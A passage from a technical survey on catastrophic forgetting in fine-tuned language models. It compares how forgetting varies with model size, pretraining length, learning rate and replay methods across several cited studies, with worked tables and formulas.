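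Most of the image networks in earlier sections had at least as many parameters as training images, but language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 to 20 tokens per parameter as the range that makes the best use of a computing budget. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models cost less to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. If each token counts as one equation, these models are much too small to fit their pretraining data exactly. An exact fit would be impossible anyway, since the same words can have different continuations.

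The same model can still be overparameterised for the fine-tuning task. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 10 million. It had about 146 pretraining tokens per parameter, but 20 parameters per fine-tuning token. The parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much room a model has for new material.

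### Larger models with more to lose

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying sentences and composing headlines. After each task they tested abilities that the training didn't target. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the smallest model lost an average of 9.5% of its starting score and the largest lost 18.4%.

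Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models forgot more because they started with higher scores. All four models ended near 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The smallest had started at 27.2%, so its score had little room to fall.

Two invented models on another four-option test show how much the choice of measure matters.

| | Before | After | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
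|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 34% | 6 | 15% | 40% |
| Large model | 70% | 61% | 9 | 13% | 20% |

The large model loses more points than the small one but a smaller share of its score. The difference in share is much clearer after subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn, because guessing accounts for most of the small model's score.

The same correction reverses the trend in BLOOMZ's reading comprehension scores, which come from school exam questions with four options.

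| BLOOMZ size | Before (%) | After all five tasks (%) | Share of score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 32% | 66% |

With the correction, the larger model still doesn't always forget less. Luo and colleagues also tested two sizes of mT0, which was trained on similar instruction data. The model with 3.7 billion parameters lost 66% of its above-chance reading score, and the one with 1.2 billion lost 55%. Their results therefore don't establish a general trend in either direction.

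Model family mattered at least as much as size. LLaMA-7B lost 34.6% of its MMLU score on average, while the similarly sized BLOOM-7.1B lost 13.5%. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B with extra training on varied instructions, lost 18.1%. All these experiments used a single order of tasks.

### One family at four sizes

Comparing models within a family avoids some of these problems. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested publicly released Qwen2.5 models before and after several kinds of further training. They counted the questions that a model first answered correctly and later got wrong, because newly learned answers can offset these losses in an average score.

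If $F$ is the fraction of questions that changed in this way, $a$ and $a'$ are the accuracies before and after, and each question has $k$ options, their corrected measure is

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\left(0,\;F-\frac{(1-a)(1-a')}{k-1}\right).$$

The subtracted term estimates how many answers changed by chance. A model can forget at most $(ka-1)/(k-1)$, the fraction of questions it answered correctly other than by chance. The table gives forgetting in percentage points and, in brackets, as a share of that maximum.

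| Further training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code | 6.8 (13.4%) | 7.6 (12.6%) | 8.0 (11.1%) | 6.4 (8.6%) |
| Instruction tuning | 8.5 (16.9%) | 8.2 (14.0%) | 8.0 (11.5%) | 6.7 (9.3%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 13.0 (27.0%) | 10.9 (18.9%) | 8.9 (13.4%) | 8.4 (11.6%) |
| Reasoning training on a small dataset | – | 7.7 (12.4%) | 5.3 (7.4%) | 3.9 (5.2%) |

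The share lost falls with every increase in model size. In the first row, the number of points lost rises with size up to 14 billion parameters, so the two measures rank real models differently too.

This is the best evidence that larger language models forget less, but the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of question. After instruction tuning, the share lost on logic questions fell from 30% in the smallest model to 6% in the largest. On general knowledge questions, it rose from 14% at 3 billion parameters to 30% at 14 billion, then fell to 22% at 32 billion.

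The correction for luck also seems too small. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest at random on each attempt. Between two attempts, 7.5% of its answers will change from right to wrong although it has forgotten nothing. The formula subtracts only 3 points, which leaves an error of 4.5 points. This error is smaller for models that know more, so it could account for about half of the fall from 8.5 to 6.7 points in the second row, but much less of the fall from 13.0 to 8.4 in the third.

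Results were less clear for instruction-tuned models that were then trained on large reasoning datasets. OpenThinker, with 7 billion parameters, forgot 12.6 points and OpenThinker2, with 32 billion, forgot 2.9, but OpenThinker3, with 7 billion, forgot 8.4. Their training recipes also differed, so size can't explain all of the difference in forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained it all.

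### Seven models from three families

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for forgetting in a wider range of abilities, including following instructions, using tools and answering in several languages. They fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data mixed with general examples. Forgetting did not consistently depend on model size. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data kept its score on a harder version of MMLU but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

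Where Thede and colleagues describe a pattern by size, the larger models usually did better. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly. Declines in mathematics and a growing tendency to refuse incomplete requests also occurred mainly in the small and medium models.

Differences between model families could hide a stronger trend with size. The small group contains Qwen and Gemma models, the medium group contains Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and the large group contains Qwen and Llama. Llama and Gemma generally forgot more than Qwen, so differences between the groups partly reflect which families they contain. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the other six models use all of theirs.

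### When a model runs out of room

Marek and colleagues studied the limit on forgetting more directly, by controlling both model size and pretraining length. They cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes.

Their argument is easy to write as an inequality. If a model has $P$ parameters that store $b$ bits each, pretraining has used $I$ bits, and the new task needs $J$ bits that the model doesn't already have, then the model must lose at least

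$$\max(0,\;I+J-bP)$$

bits. Suppose the 6-million-parameter model can hold 18 million bits and the new task needs 4 million. If pretraining has already used 17 million, at least 3 million have to go. If pretraining has used only 5 million, nothing has to go, although ordinary fine-tuning may still overwrite a great deal.

To test the limit, the researchers needed a training method that forgets as little as possible. They added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data:

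$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. A larger $\lambda$ keeps them closer to the original.

In the first experiment, they pretrained models with 6 million parameters on different mixtures of English and Spanish, using 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. None of the mixtures gave a low loss in both languages. A lack of capacity therefore probably explains some of the forgetting here, unlike in the early digit and photograph experiments.

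They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish with the penalty. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and $\lambda$ determined how much worse.

Further experiments separated the effects of pretraining length and model size. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more. When models of different sizes were pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Matching the loss removes the larger models' initial advantage, but larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so this comparison varies the amount of pretraining as well as the size.

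Each model trained until it reached a fixed target loss on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot a lot. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily pretrained models never reached the target. Slow training might explain some of these failures, although the poor results of joint training make a shortage of capacity more plausible.

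The pattern was similar when models were pretrained on educational web pages and then trained on mathematical text. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in terms of wasted pretraining. A value of 90% means the final model predicts general text as well as one pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less with or without the penalty, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

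Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from size and loss instead of measuring the stored information. They found no sign of the limit in their one experiment with a billion-parameter model. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the penalty removed almost all forgetting on three general tests. Meta had trained that model on trillions of tokens, so even a heavily pretrained model may have enough room for a narrow new skill. The tests may also be too coarse to detect small losses.

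### Models that pretrain for too long

A model can also become harder to fine-tune as its pretraining continues. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. They found no such decline in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

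This fits the idea that tokens per parameter matter more than size. The decline in the smaller model began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger models had seen only about 430. If the same ratio applied to them, their decline would begin after more than 17 trillion tokens. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish such a rule, and the checkpoints differed in the learning rate they had reached during pretraining.

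To remove that last difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models pretrained for longer, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Random noise teaches the model nothing new, so a shortage of capacity can't explain why noise raised the loss more in these models.

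They explain it with a two-layer linear network that learns the strongest features of its data first. Feature $i$ has strength $\sigma_i^{\text{pre}}$ in the pretraining task and $\sigma_i^{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning moves every feature the network has learned to its new strength, but leaves the unlearned ones at zero. In the ideal case, learning one more feature before fine-tuning changes the final pretraining loss by

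$$(\sigma_i^{\text{ft}}-\sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2-(\sigma_i^{\text{pre}})^2.$$

This is positive when the fine-tuning strength is more than twice the pretraining strength. For example, with a pretraining strength of 1 and a fine-tuning strength of 3, the feature adds 1 to the loss of a network that never learned it, but 4 to the loss of a network that learned it and was then fine-tuned. The extra pretraining does harm because it gives fine-tuning another feature to change.

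Forgetting in this model comes from conflict, since the two tasks require different outputs for the same inputs. The English and Spanish tasks don't conflict in this way, so the two studies seem to describe different causes of a similar pattern. Replay should help distinguish them, because a model that is fragile but has spare capacity should learn without forgetting if its old predictions are protected. The 6-million-parameter model with 17,000 tokens per parameter failed this test, which suggests that it lacked capacity. Nobody seems to have run the test on the OLMo-1B checkpoints.

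### Learning rates and replay

Luo and colleagues used one learning rate for all sizes of BLOOMZ and mT0, and Thede and colleagues used one for all seven of their models. This may put larger models at a disadvantage. Both studies used versions of Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A wider layer adds up more of these changes, so a wider model's outputs may change more. It would be fairer to tune the learning rate for each size and compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

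Springer and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each OLMo-1B checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate probably doesn't explain the decline they found. A smaller rate can reduce the damage in a heavily pretrained model, but the model may then learn the new task less well. For four of the six fine-tuning tasks, their small models' performance on the original kind of text eventually declined with longer pretraining, even with tuned rates.

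Marek and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate at a fixed size of 6 million parameters. They pretrained every model to the same loss on English and fine-tuned it to the same loss on Spanish. Models forgot least with a high rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning. Below a certain point, halving the fine-tuning rate doubled the number of steps and brought no benefit. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data allowed a high rate, and therefore much faster training, with little forgetting.

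Developers often can't obtain a model's original pretraining data, but they can replay text that the model generates itself. A model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in sequence this way (addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000) without forgetting any of them, whereas accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay. In the Verilog experiment, text generated by the model worked as well as text from another model's pretraining data, as long as the penalty compared predictions. Training the model directly to predict the other model's data caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because predicting that data was itself a new task.

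Limiting how far the weights move is less effective. Thede and colleagues separately tried LoRA, the added-weights method from the robot experiments, and merging the fine-tuned model with the original. Both reduced forgetting, but the models gained less on the legal tasks. In the experiment with 205 million parameters, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas with the replay penalty it learned mathematics with very little forgetting.

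### Lost answers and lost knowledge

Like the image networks, language models can score lower without losing the underlying information. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating sequences that used the other rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in a sequence and use them to predict what came next. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

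A model stopped using the missing rules after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, and lost the ability to interpret them after a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. With a tenth of the learning rate, the first change takes 10 times as many steps and the second takes 100 times as many. At the lower rate, a run just long enough to change the model's behaviour therefore gets only a tenth as far towards erasing its ability to interpret the rules. Since the comparisons by size test only the models' outputs, some of the differences between sizes may reflect how quickly models change their behaviour instead of how much ability they lose.
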